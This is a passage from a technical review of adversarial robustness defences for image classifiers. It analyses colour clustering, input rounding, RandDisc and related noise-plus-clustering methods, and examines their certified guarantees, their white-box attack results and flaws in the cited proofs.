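$$\frac{\Gamma}{8} + 6\nu < \frac{7\Gamma}{8} - 6\nu,$$

which is the same condition as $\Gamma > 16\nu$. Every pixel then goes to the right centre, and the attacker has no effect on what the classifier receives.

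The clustered image still differs from the skeleton, because each colour may be off by up to $\nu$. If the base classifier tolerates this recolouring, the defended system tolerates attacks five times as large, which Chen and colleagues call a fivefold boost in robustness. The factor of five depends on the assumed separation. If the true colours were more than $32\nu$ apart, the same calculation would give a factor of eleven. The theorem therefore mainly specifies what the data must look like: a few colours, wide gaps between them and little noise around each.

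### Certifying individual images

Real images don't come with a list of true colours, but Chen and colleagues derived a check that works for any image and codebook. For each pixel, they list all the centres that could be nearest after an attack. If $c^*$ is the nearest centre to $x_i$ before the attack, the list contains every centre $c$ with

$$\|x_i - c\| \le \|x_i - c^*\| + 2\epsilon.$$

The factor of two is there because a single change can move the pixel $\epsilon$ away from $c^*$ and $\epsilon$ closer to $c$. The defender then runs the base classifier on every image that can be assembled from these lists. If the classifier labels them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on this image.

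Unlike a certificate from randomised smoothing, this local certificate has no sampling error, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of undecided pixels. Thirty undecided pixels with two possible centres each give about a billion images to check. Chen and colleagues gave up on an image and counted it as uncertified when the number of combinations exceeded a limit between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$, depending on the budget.

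With two centres, clustering had a certified accuracy of 97.43% on the 10,000 MNIST test images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and 96.43% at 0.1. The best published certificate at 0.1 was then 94.18%, from a much more complicated method. Certified accuracy dropped to 69.01% at 0.15, 24.96% at 0.2 and 4.31% at 0.3, mostly because the check required too much computation to finish on many images. At 0.3, it was abandoned for 95.67% of the images and found a wrong label for only 0.02%.

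For CIFAR-10, the paper computes no certificate and only counts the combinations. In the median MNIST image, the attacker can move about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other centre, which gives $2^{47}$ combinations. (The paper gives 47 as the number of combinations, but its formula yields $2^{47}$.) In the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 centres, there are about $300^{276}$ combinations, a number with 684 digits. That is too many to check one by one, but it does not prove that an attack exists, since the classifier could in principle give all of them the same label.

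### White-box tests

Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks exist by attacking the complete system with gradients, using BPDA to get past the rounding step. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, for evenly spaced levels in each colour channel. The ordinary classifiers had no adversarial training, and no classifier in the table was trained on rounded images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs.

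| Dataset and levels | Base classifier | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | ordinary | 0.3 | 99.17 / 0.00 | 98.76 / 75.39 |
| MNIST, 2 | adversarially trained | 0.3 | 98.40 / 92.72 | 98.18 / 97.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | ordinary | 0.1 | 91.18 / 0.00 | 77.18 / 38.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 | adversarially trained | 0.1 | 86.26 / 71.53 | 82.68 / 66.52 |
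| CIFAR-10, 8 | ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01 / 4.20 | 83.66 / 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | adversarially trained | 8/255 | 87.25 / 45.50 | 86.51 / 46.80 |
| GTSRB, 8 | ordinary | 8/255 | 97.35 / 7.83 | 95.06 / 18.28 |
| GTSRB, 8 | adversarially trained | 8/255 | 94.11 / 74.34 | 93.08 / 74.46 |
| ImageNet, 8 | ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50 / 27.50 | 88.10 / 30.80 |
| ImageNet, 8 | adversarially trained | 4/255 | 96.40 / 5.20 | 94.00 / 12.90 |

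On MNIST, rounding barely lowers clean accuracy and raises the robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 0% to 75.39%. On CIFAR-10, it reduces clean accuracy by more than 11 points and adds about 5 points of robust accuracy, against perturbations of only up to 2/255. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier gains 1.3 points. The figures for the ordinary ImageNet classifier are probably too high with and without rounding, because the attack took only a single step.

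Coarser rounding makes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy steeper. With two levels per channel, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has 18.05% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy falls to 38.30%. Retraining on rounded images recovers much of the loss, giving 80.38% clean accuracy and 46.44% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained classifier without rounding has higher clean accuracy than the retrained one and about the same robust accuracy at 8/255, four times the budget.

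Learned codebooks preserve images better than plain rounding but add little robustness. With 300 colours from the density algorithm, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 91.30% clean accuracy and 7.60% robust accuracy at 2/255; with 300 from k-medoids, it reaches 92.73% and 8.56%. Both codebooks keep more clean accuracy than rounding to eight levels per channel, which allows 512 colours, but they are slightly less robust. K-medoids did better on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy rose to 48.44% for the ordinary classifier and 73.63% for the adversarially trained one.

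When Chen and colleagues reduced the density codebook for CIFAR-10 from 300 centres to 10, robust accuracy rose from 7.60% to 16.40% for the ordinary classifier but fell from 46.90% to 34.70% for the adversarially trained one. They suggest that adversarial training has already moved the decision boundary away from the images, so closely spaced centres do little harm and coarse clustering mainly destroys information.

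Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, found some of these figures too favourable. When they attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier behind the density codebook at 8/255 instead of 2/255, its robust accuracy was 0.00%. On MNIST, a classifier retrained on clustered images kept 79.79% accuracy under the gradient attack, but only 1.6% on a sample of 500 images under Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. The MNIST classifier without retraining kept 78.0% under Square Attack, close to its 77.37% under the gradient attack. Clustering therefore seems to protect the classifier that was not retrained, while the retrained one appeared robust because of gradient masking.

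Rounding has recently returned as a defence for large general-purpose image models, which are expensive to retrain. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) rounded the inputs to DINOv2, a model that many applications use unchanged, and tested the defence on photographs at a budget of 3/255. PGD reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 94.89% to 0%. Rounding to three levels per channel gave 85.85% accuracy on clean images and 80.08% under PGD. Dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, raised these figures to 91.74% and 87.81%.

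These attackers ignored the preprocessing. Belousov and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on dithering, which lowered accuracy by a few more points. The attack looks weak, because one of its variants, which rounds the image at every step, leaves even the undefended model at 91.61% accuracy. Dithering is designed to preserve the average brightness of small areas, so it should let through any part of a perturbation that is smooth at that scale.

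### Why natural images defeat the method

MNIST comes close to the idealised model because nearly all its pixels are black or almost white. A black pixel can rise by 0.3 and still round to 0. Chen and colleagues plotted the colours of the CIFAR-10 training images and found about four million distinct colours but no clearly separate clusters. The only visible structure was a dense band along the line of greys from black to white. The density algorithm places its centres along this band, so they are close together and represent strong colours badly.

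Seven levels in each of three channels give 343 cluster centres that are at least 42 steps apart on the 256-step scale. But natural colours also fall between these centres, so a small change can move some of them across a border to a different centre. If values were spread evenly, rounding to eight levels would put 11% of them close enough to a border to cross it with a budget of 2/255, and 44% with a budget of 8/255. A colour pixel has three values, so an attacker could move about 29% of pixels to another centre with the smaller budget and 82% with the larger one.

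Moving pixels across cluster borders causes an error only if it changes the classifier's prediction. Chen and colleagues argue that with an ordinary classifier it almost certainly will, because nearly every image lies very close to inputs that the classifier mislabels. A codebook fine enough to preserve accuracy leaves the attacker a huge number of clustered images within the budget, and the classifier is likely to mislabel at least one of them. This argument is plausible but has not been proved. It fits the results on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy depends far more on the base classifier than on the codebook.

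Training on clustered images does not remove the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with 50 colours, robust accuracy was nearly 100% on the training images but never above 50% on the test images. They argue that the classifier learns the correct labels for the clustered images an attacker can produce from the training set, but an attacker can produce different ones from a new image.

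### A separate codebook for each image

Feng and colleagues object that an individual image may have well-separated colours even if the whole dataset does not. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white. They proved the advantage of clustering each image separately for digits drawn in any two shades of grey at least $w$ steps apart. Their defence puts the border halfway between each image's darkest and brightest shades, which assigns every pixel to the correct group under any change smaller than $w/4$. With any fixed codebook, some of these images have a shade right next to a border, so a change of a single step can split a uniform area in two.

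Computing the codebook from the attacked image lets the attacker influence it. A fixed border exactly halfway between the two shades would tolerate changes of almost $w/2$. The attacker can shift a computed border by up to $\epsilon$ by altering the darkest and brightest pixels, and can move other pixels towards it by another $\epsilon$, which halves the tolerance.

For colour images, Feng and colleagues used a version of k-means that keeps only centres at least a minimum distance apart, and adversarially trained the classifier with this step included. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 51.72% without clustering and 50.14% with it. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, clustering raised robust accuracy from 43.89% to 45.24%. Blurring the image before clustering raised it to 53.33%, although blurring alone gave 41.38%, plausibly because blurring brings the values of isolated altered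 pixels closer to those of their neighbours, so that clustering can assign them correctly.

The gains were larger under $\ell_2$ attacks. At a budget of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, per-image clustering raised robust accuracy from 20.15% to 29.45%, and blurring raised it further to 38.46%. But the method depended on a robust base classifier. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy after blurring and clustering was 0.40% at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and retraining on the processed images raised it to 2.46%.

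### From pixels to patches

Chen and colleagues claim that their argument extends to defences that cluster whole patches of pixels, and to thermometer encoding, which rounds each value and then writes the level as a string of zeros and ones. The claim is straightforward for thermometer encoding, because the new notation doesn't move the borders between levels. They offer neither a proof nor an experiment for patches. Patch clusters also have borders, and an attacker can change every value in a patch at once, but whether natural patches cluster better than natural colours would have to be tested.

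Image tokenizers provide some indirect evidence. A tokenizer is a neural network that turns an image into a list of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked classifiers built on two tokenizers, TiTok and UniTok. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 2.6% with TiTok and from 99.2% to 0% with UniTok.

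The attacker does not need to know the codebook. Pushing the vectors as far as possible from their original positions before the clustering step was often nearly as effective as attacking the whole classifier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then adversarially trained only the network that produces the vectors and left the codebook unchanged. After training with perturbations of up to 8/255, the UniTok classifier had 91.5% accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255, while its clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

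The same codebook thus gave almost no protection behind a fragile network, though robustness was good when the codebook followed a stable one. The network can enlarge the attacker's change before the clustering step, so this result does not directly test clustering raw patches. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes the weaknesses of this clustering step as underexplored.

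### Rounding inside the network

Engineers also round the signals between a neural network's layers to a few bits, to save memory and computation. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) found that this made networks more vulnerable to small perturbations, although rounding might be expected to remove them. On CIFAR-10, a network with 5-bit signals had nearly the same clean accuracy as the full-precision version, 94.7% against 94.8%. Under the single-step FGSM attack at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 30.2%, against 39.3% for the full-precision version. With 4-bit signals, it fell to 19.0%.

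To explain this, Lin and colleagues measured how far an attack moves the signals after the first layer, relative to their size, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the shift at small budgets and increased it at budgets above about 3/255. This is the border effect again, since small shifts usually stay within one level and larger ones jump to the next. The shift also grew from layer to layer, faster with fewer bits, so a perturbation that rounding could remove at first can grow until rounding magnifies it.

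This growth can be faster for an attacker's change than for ordinary rounding error. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives that the combined effect of ordinary rounding errors in a plain network grows only with the square root of the number of layers, assuming each layer preserves the relative size of a small error. In the worst case, an attacker's change can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer can stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, sixteen layers can stretch it by about 18.

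The remedy of Lin and colleagues, defensive quantisation, limits this stretching. The largest factor by which a layer can enlarge a change is its Lipschitz constant, and the constant of the whole network is at most the product of those of its layers. During training, they add the penalty

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\|W_l^{T}W_l - I\|^2,$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $\beta$ sets the strength. The penalty pushes each matrix towards one that preserves lengths, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

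With this penalty, rounding slightly improved robustness to FGSM instead of reducing it. At one setting of $\beta$, accuracy at 8/255 was 49.1% for the full-precision network and 51.8% for the 5-bit version. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement over the original 39.3%, and rounding added only 2.7 points. PGD was much more damaging. At the same budget, accuracy was 4% for a network with 1-bit signals and the penalty, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Combined with adversarial training on PGD examples, defensive quantisation raised robust accuracy from 44% to 50%.

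Other studies of rounding inside networks have found different effects. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) cites one that found better resistance to attacks, one in which robustness neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of bits, and one that suggests a critical attack strength at which rounding makes almost no difference. If rounding removes small shifts and magnifies large ones, we should expect some disagreement, because the result depends on the attack budget, the number of bits and how much the network stretches a change before each rounding step.

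## Adding noise and then clustering: the algorithm and its guarantee

RandDisc adds noise before clustering to protect the pixels near the borders between clusters. Zhang and Liang proved a guarantee for this combination that holds for any base classifier and against any attacker whose changes stay within a certain limit, even one who knows the whole defence. That limit depends heavily on the images, and for photographs it is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

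### The algorithm

RandDisc first computes a codebook from the image and then applies it to the same image:

1. Pick $s$ pixels of the image at random, allowing repeats.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each of them.
3. Choose $k$ of the resulting colours as cluster centres.
4. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of the image.
5. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest centre and pass the result to the base classifier.

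Steps 4 and 5 apply the earlier maps $N_\sigma$ and $Q_C$. Below, $n_i$ is the noise that step 4 adds to pixel $x_i$, and $r_C(x_i)$ is the centre that replaces the pixel in step 5.

Zhang and Liang sampled $s = 100$ pixels per image. For MNIST digits they used two centres and set both $\tau$ and $\sigma$ to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet photographs they used five centres and set both to 32, on a scale from 0 to 255.

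Any selection rule will do in step 3. In Zhang and Liang's experiments, each new centre is drawn at random from the noisy samples, with probability proportional to $\exp(40\,m^2)$, where $m$ is the sample's distance to the nearest centre already chosen and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A sample at distance 1 is about $10^{13}$ times as likely to be drawn as one at distance 0.5, so the rule nearly always picks the farthest sample. It imitates the first stage of k-means++, a common clustering method, but omits the later rounds of averaging because they would have blocked the attacker's gradients, and Zhang and Liang wanted PGD to work properly against their defence.

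The two kinds of noise have different purposes. The pixel noise $\sigma$ makes it harder for an attacker to push a pixel across the border between two clusters. Suppose the centres are 0 (black) and 1 (white) and $\sigma$ is 0.15. A pixel at 0.10 goes to the white centre 0.4% of the time, and if the attacker raises it to 0.20, that share grows only to 2.3%, because the pixel is still far from the border at 0.5. Raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 would always turn it from black to white without noise, but with noise it only raises the probability of white from 37% to 63%. The drawback is that the pixel at 0.45 turns white 37% of the time even when nobody has attacked the image.

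The codebook noise $\tau$ protects the centres, which RandDisc computes from the attacked image. Without this noise, a small change to the sampled pixels would shift the centres predictably.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, clean accuracy fell from 97.1% to 88.6% with RandDisc. Zhang and Liang describe avoiding this loss as an open challenge.

### A smooth version

Rounding to the nearest centre has no useful gradient, so Zhang and Liang also define a smooth version called randomised mixture (RandMix). It uses the same codebook and the same noise, but returns a weighted average of all the centres:

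$$m_C(x_i) = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, e^{-\alpha\|x_i + n_i - c_j\|_2^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha\|x_i + n_i - c_j\|_2^2}}.$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the nearest centre dominates more, and in the limit RandMix becomes RandDisc. Zhang and Liang used $\alpha = 40$ for values between 0 and 1. With centres at 0 and 1, a noisy pixel at 0.45 then becomes 0.02 and one at 0.55 becomes 0.98, so RandMix and RandDisc differ noticeably only within about 0.05 of the border.

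RandMix can itself serve as a defence, and it lowered clean accuracy less than RandDisc did on the same photographs (to 92.7%, compared with 88.6%). An attacker can also run PGD on RandMix and use the resulting images against RandDisc.

### From KL divergence to a guarantee

The proof compares two probability distributions. RandDisc turns the original image $x$ into a random image $\tilde x$ and the attacked image $x'$ into a random image $\tilde x'$. If the two distributions are nearly the same, no base classifier can label them very differently. Zhang and Liang measure the difference by the KL divergence,

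$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_z P(z) \ln \frac{P(z)}{P'(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous values. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

For noise alone, the calculation is short. The noise in each value is independent, so the divergences of the single values add up. Two Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ whose means differ by $\delta_i$ have a divergence of $\delta_i^2/2\sigma^2$. For an image with $d$ values and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, this gives

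$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde x \,\|\, \tilde x') = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \le \frac{d\,\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Zhang and Liang account for the clustering step with the data processing inequality, under which applying the same map, even a random one, to two random inputs never increases their KL divergence. This holds because anyone who could tell the outputs apart could tell the inputs apart by applying the map first. With a fixed codebook, clustering is such a map, so RandDisc's divergence is at most that of noise alone.

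A codebook computed from the image needs a second term. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into the divergence between the two codebooks and the divergence between the clustered pixels when both images use the same codebook. The codebook is a function of $s$ noisy pixels, so by the data processing inequality its divergence is at most that of those pixels. Each of them has $q$ colour channels and contributes at most $q\epsilon^2/2\tau^2$. The result is their Proposition 1:

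$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde x \,\|\, \tilde x') \le \frac{s q \epsilon^2}{2\tau^2} + \sum_i \max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_C\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(r_C(x_i) \,\|\, r_C(x_i + \Delta)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is outside the average over codebooks because the attacker must choose the change $\Delta$ before RandDisc draws the codebook. For a colour pixel, Zhang and Liang look for the maximum only at the eight corners of the budget, where every channel changes by the full $\epsilon$. They argue that the divergence is nearly linear in $\Delta$ for small budgets. Its leading term is actually quadratic, because the divergence has its minimum, with zero slope, at $\Delta = 0$. But this quadratic is convex, so it also reaches its maximum at a corner. For larger budgets, checking only the corners needs separate justification.

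A bound on the divergence becomes a guarantee about labels in two further steps. By the data processing inequality again, the divergence between the two distributions of labels is no larger than the divergence between the preprocessed images. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ:

$$|P(A) - P'(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P')}.$$

Let $M$ be the margin on the original image, meaning the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one. The attack can lower the first probability and raise the second by at most this amount each, so the margin falls by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The correct label remains the most likely one if

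$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde x \,\|\, \tilde x') < \tfrac{1}{2} M^2.$$

Zhang and Liang state this condition correctly in their text, but their formal proposition reverses the inequality, requiring the divergence bound to be larger than $\frac{1}{2}M^2$. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) restates the condition with the correct inequality.

Since the margin is at most 1, the divergence must be below 0.5 even for an image that the system always labels correctly. With a margin of 0.8, it must be below 0.32.

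The guarantee applies to a majority vote over several independent runs. If $\gamma$ is the amount by which $\frac{1}{2}M^2$ exceeds the divergence bound, the proposition limits the probability of a wrong vote to $K e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ for $K$ labels and $m$ runs. With ten labels and $\gamma = 0.1$, 461 runs bring this limit below 0.1%. Pinsker's inequality also bounds the attack's effect on a single run, which the smoothing certificate does not cover. If the divergence is 0.1, the attack lowers the probability of the correct label by at most 22 points.

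Zhang and Liang use random samples to compute the margin, and also the divergence when there is no formula for it. They describe no allowance for sampling error, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure includes one in every certificate.

### What clustering saves

The table shows how much clustering reduces the divergence for a single grey pixel, with cluster centres fixed at 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$. In every row the attacker raises the pixel's value by 0.10.

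| Pixel value | Probability of the white centre | KL, noise alone | KL, noise and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.10 | 0.04% → 0.4% | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.4% → 2.3% | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 37% → 63% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Clustering reduces the divergence by a factor of about 90 for a black pixel, but by only a little more than a third for a pixel on the border. For very small changes at the border, $2/\pi$ of the divergence remains, or about 64%, for any $\sigma$. How much the guarantee improves on noise alone therefore depends on how far pixels lie from the borders. Clustering without noise also works only when pixels lie away from the borders.

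Clustering reduces the KL divergence only if it rounds different noisy values to the same output. On a grey image with two centres, RandMix turns each noisy value into a different output, so the noisy value can be recovered from the output. The KL divergence is therefore unchanged, and in the last row it would be 0.22 instead of 0.14. A proof of this kind shows no benefit from clustering in RandMix, although RandMix's output is almost the same as RandDisc's.

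An entirely black MNIST image is the best case. With noise alone, the sum over 784 pixels reaches the limit of 0.5 at a budget of 0.0054. With clustering and fixed centres, it reaches the limit at 0.059, a budget eleven times as large. The smoothing certificate is tighter than the KL argument but does not use the clusters. At $\sigma = 0.15$ and with 100,000 noisy copies, it could cover a budget of at most 0.020. The KL bound can therefore certify a larger budget than smoothing for strongly clustered images.

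Real digits have grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, and these quickly use up the allowance of 0.5. At a budget of 0.059, ten pixels right on the border use up all of it.

### The certified results on digits

To lower the sum, Zhang and Liang shrank the digits before applying RandDisc and enlarged them afterwards. They shrank them with max-pooling, which divides the image into small windows and keeps the largest value from each. Pooling leaves fewer values to add up, and the attacker still cannot change any of them by more than $\epsilon$. The enlargement counts as part of the base classifier, so the proof still applies.

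They chose the amount of shrinking separately for each range of budgets. The next table gives the resulting image size if the pooling uses no padding. The other two columns show the result of applying Proposition 1 at the largest budget in each range, one for an all-black image with fixed centres at 0 and 1, and the other for a codebook computed from 100 sampled pixels with $\tau = 0.15$.

| Largest $\ell_\infty$ budget | Pooled image | Pixel term, all-black image | Codebook term |
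|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28 × 28 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 14 × 14 | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| 0.07 | 9 × 9 | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| 0.10 | 7 × 7 | 0.12 | 22.2 |
| 0.30 | 4 × 4 | 1.5 | 200 |

The pixel term alone would allow a certificate at budgets up to 0.10, but the codebook term rules one out in every row. The codebook term passes 0.5 at a budget of 0.015, and shrinking the image does not reduce it. To keep it below 0.5 at a budget of 0.10, the defender would have to sample at most two pixels or raise $\tau$ above 1, the full range from black to white.

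Yet Zhang and Liang report that certified accuracy with shrinking was higher than the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack at every budget, including 0.1, where the undefended classifier scored 12.0%. Proposition 1 can't give that result with the experimental settings they list, and they don't say how they treated the codebook term. Their definition of RandDisc allows centres that don't depend on the image, which make the term zero. If they used such centres, the certified curve is valid for that variant but not for the version they attacked, whose centres depend on the image. If they computed centres from the image and left the term out, the curve is not a certificate.

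The bound of $s q \epsilon^2/2\tau^2$ is probably loose, because it includes all 100 sampled pixels, while RandDisc keeps only two as centres. A direct bound on the distribution of the centres might be much smaller. It would still have to account for the first centre, which is a noisy copy of one random pixel and can contribute up to 0.22 at a budget of 0.1.

Even a valid curve would combine five different systems, one for each range of budgets, but a defender has to choose one degree of shrinking before knowing the attacker's budget. Without shrinking, certified accuracy fell but accuracy under attack rose, which Zhang and Liang take as a sign that the lower bound has much room for improvement. For digits, a certificate may not need noise, since Chen and colleagues certified over 96% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.1 with clustering alone.

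### Photographs and the smoothing certificate

On ImageNet, RandDisc's certified accuracy is above zero only for perturbation budgets below about 0.1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the smallest possible change is 1, about ten times that limit.

The formulas explain this figure. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with $\sigma = 32$ the divergence for noise alone reaches 0.5 at a budget of $32/\sqrt{268{,}203}$, or 0.06 levels. Zhang and Liang found that clustering reduced the bound to about a third. Because the divergence grows with the square of the budget, the largest certifiable budget rises only by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, to about 0.11. The codebook term has little effect here because 100 sampled pixels are a tiny part of the image.

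A reduction to a third is small compared with the factor of 90 for a black pixel. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that natural colours do not form well-separated clusters. With noise of 32 levels and only five centres, many pixels probably have a real chance of being assigned to more than one centre.

The same certificate looks less weak against an attacker who changes few values. For noise alone, the condition $\|\delta\|_2^2/2\sigma^2 < \frac{1}{2}M^2$ simplifies to

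$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma M.$$

With a margin close to 1, this covers an attacker who changes about a thousand of the 268,203 values by one level each.

The smoothing certificate gives a larger radius than the KL argument from the same vote shares. In the earlier example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the KL radius is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ and the smoothing radius is 0.64. For shares of 99% and 1%, they are 0.49 and 1.16. The difference grows because the KL radius, $\sigma M$, cannot exceed $\sigma$, whereas the smoothing radius can reach $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 noisy copies. Even when the top two labels are almost tied, the smoothing radius is about 25% larger.

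The smoothing certificate also applies to clustering with a fixed codebook. At $\sigma = 32$, it could cover up to 0.23 levels per value in the photograph, about twice as much as the KL bound, without taking the clusters into account. It does not apply to RandDisc's codebook, which is computed from separately drawn noisy pixels. With a small change to the algorithm, the defender could choose the centres from the same noisy copy that they later cluster. The certificate would then hold even though the centres depend on the image, because the whole procedure would use only that copy.

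In both certificates, the largest budget per value shrinks with the square root of the number of values. *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization* (Vijitbenjaronk, 2019) claims a weaker dependence on this number for a related defence. That defence also randomly replaces inputs with points from a small set, works with any classifier, and has a lower bound on accuracy that draws on information theory and computational geometry.

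### From pixels to patches

Dong and Mao cluster small square patches of the image instead of single pixels. They start from a result in information theory that, for a given number of centres, rounding all the values jointly is most accurate. A patch of 2 by 2 colour pixels is a point in twelve-dimensional space, and they argue that natural images have more structure there than in the three dimensions of colour.

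The first algorithm, patched RandDisc (pRD), cuts the image into non-overlapping patches. A CIFAR-10 image yields 256 patches of four pixels each. The algorithm adds noise to every patch and runs k-means on the noisy patches to find $k$ centre patches. It then adds fresh noise to each original patch and replaces the result with the nearest centre.

The second algorithm, sliding-window RandDisc (swRD), takes a patch at every possible position, so neighbouring patches overlap. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image yields 841 of them, and most pixels belong to sixteen. After rounding each patch as before, swRD sets each pixel to a weighted average of the values that the rounded patches give it. A patch $p$ with rounded version $\hat p$ has a weight proportional to

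$$\exp\big(-\beta\,\|p - \hat p\|_2^2\big),$$

so patches close to their centre count for more. The averaging blends patches into each other and gives the image more colours than the codebook contains. Both algorithms work with an unchanged classifier. Dong and Mao also trained classifiers on the rounded images, which can raise the margin $M$ that the guarantee needs.

They used noise of 4 levels out of 255 for both kinds, much less than the 32 Zhang and Liang used for the ImageNet photographs. With so little noise, the argument behind Proposition 1 is almost useless, because their codebook depends on noisy copies of all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the bound on its divergence stays below 0.5 only for budgets under 0.07 levels.

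Dong and Mao therefore estimated the divergence numerically. They took an image and its attacked version, computed 10,000 random codebooks from each, and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each set. They estimated the divergence between the two mixtures from 100,000 samples. RandDisc had the lower divergence at small budgets, while pRD and swRD had much lower divergence at large budgets. They concluded that the patch methods have higher certified accuracy when the budget is large.

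A certificate must cover every change within the budget, and each of these estimates concerns only one, so that conclusion doesn't follow. PGD searches for a change that makes the classifier err, and a different change may shift the codebook more. For example, an attacker could brighten the whole image by 8 levels. If k-means puts about 26 patches in each of ten clusters, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each centre from 4 levels to about 0.8. The attack moves every centre by 8 levels, or ten standard deviations, so the codebook distributions for the original and brightened images hardly overlap. Brightening might not fool the classifier, but a guarantee based on KL divergence has to allow for it.

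The estimates are also uncertain. Dong and Mao report that the estimates are highly sensitive to the number of Gaussians in the mixture, which they set to two for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. They also found that, for a given codebook, the clustered patches or pixels contribute only about 0.00001 to the divergence. This is surprisingly little, because with noise of 4 levels, a single grey pixel halfway between two centres contributes about 1.2 if the attacker moves it by 8 levels.

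swRD has two further problems. First, the bound adds up the divergences of single pixels, which is valid for independent pixels, but neighbouring pixels share patches and therefore noise. Second, the weights, as Dong and Mao define them, depend on the patch before noise is added. For a given codebook, each pixel then has a finite list of possible values, which change with the input. If two images lead to different lists, the KL divergence between their output distributions is infinite, however similar the images look. Computing the weights from the noisy patch would avoid this. As they stand, pRD and swRD have no certificate at the budgets in Dong and Mao's experiments, so the evidence for them has to come from testing them against attacks.

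### Clustering with random borders

Noise and clustering can also be combined in a single step, by placing the border between centres at random. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, proved a guarantee for this under the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. For each value $x_i$ between 0 and 1, the defender draws a threshold $t_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the defender replaces $x_i$ with the midpoint of the part that contains it:

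$$\tilde x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\min(t_i, 1) + \mathbf{1}[x_i > t_i]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[x_i > t_i]$ is 1 if the value exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 1 or more does not split the range, so the value always becomes 0.5. For $\lambda$ below 0.5, the defender repeats the thresholds at intervals of $2\lambda$, which is equivalent to rounding to a randomly shifted grid.

The attacker changes $\tilde x_i$ only if the threshold falls between the old and the new value, which happens with probability $|\delta_i|/2\lambda$. The probability that anything in the preprocessed image changes is at most the sum of these,

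$$\mathbb{P}[\tilde x \ne \tilde x'] \le \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

The vote share of any label can therefore change by at most $\|\delta\|_1/2\lambda$, so it is a Lipschitz function of the input with constant $1/2\lambda$. If the top label leads the runner-up by a gap $g$, no attack of $\ell_1$ size below $\lambda g$ can change the winner. Unlike with fixed borders, it doesn't matter where the original values lie, because no value is close to a border in every draw.

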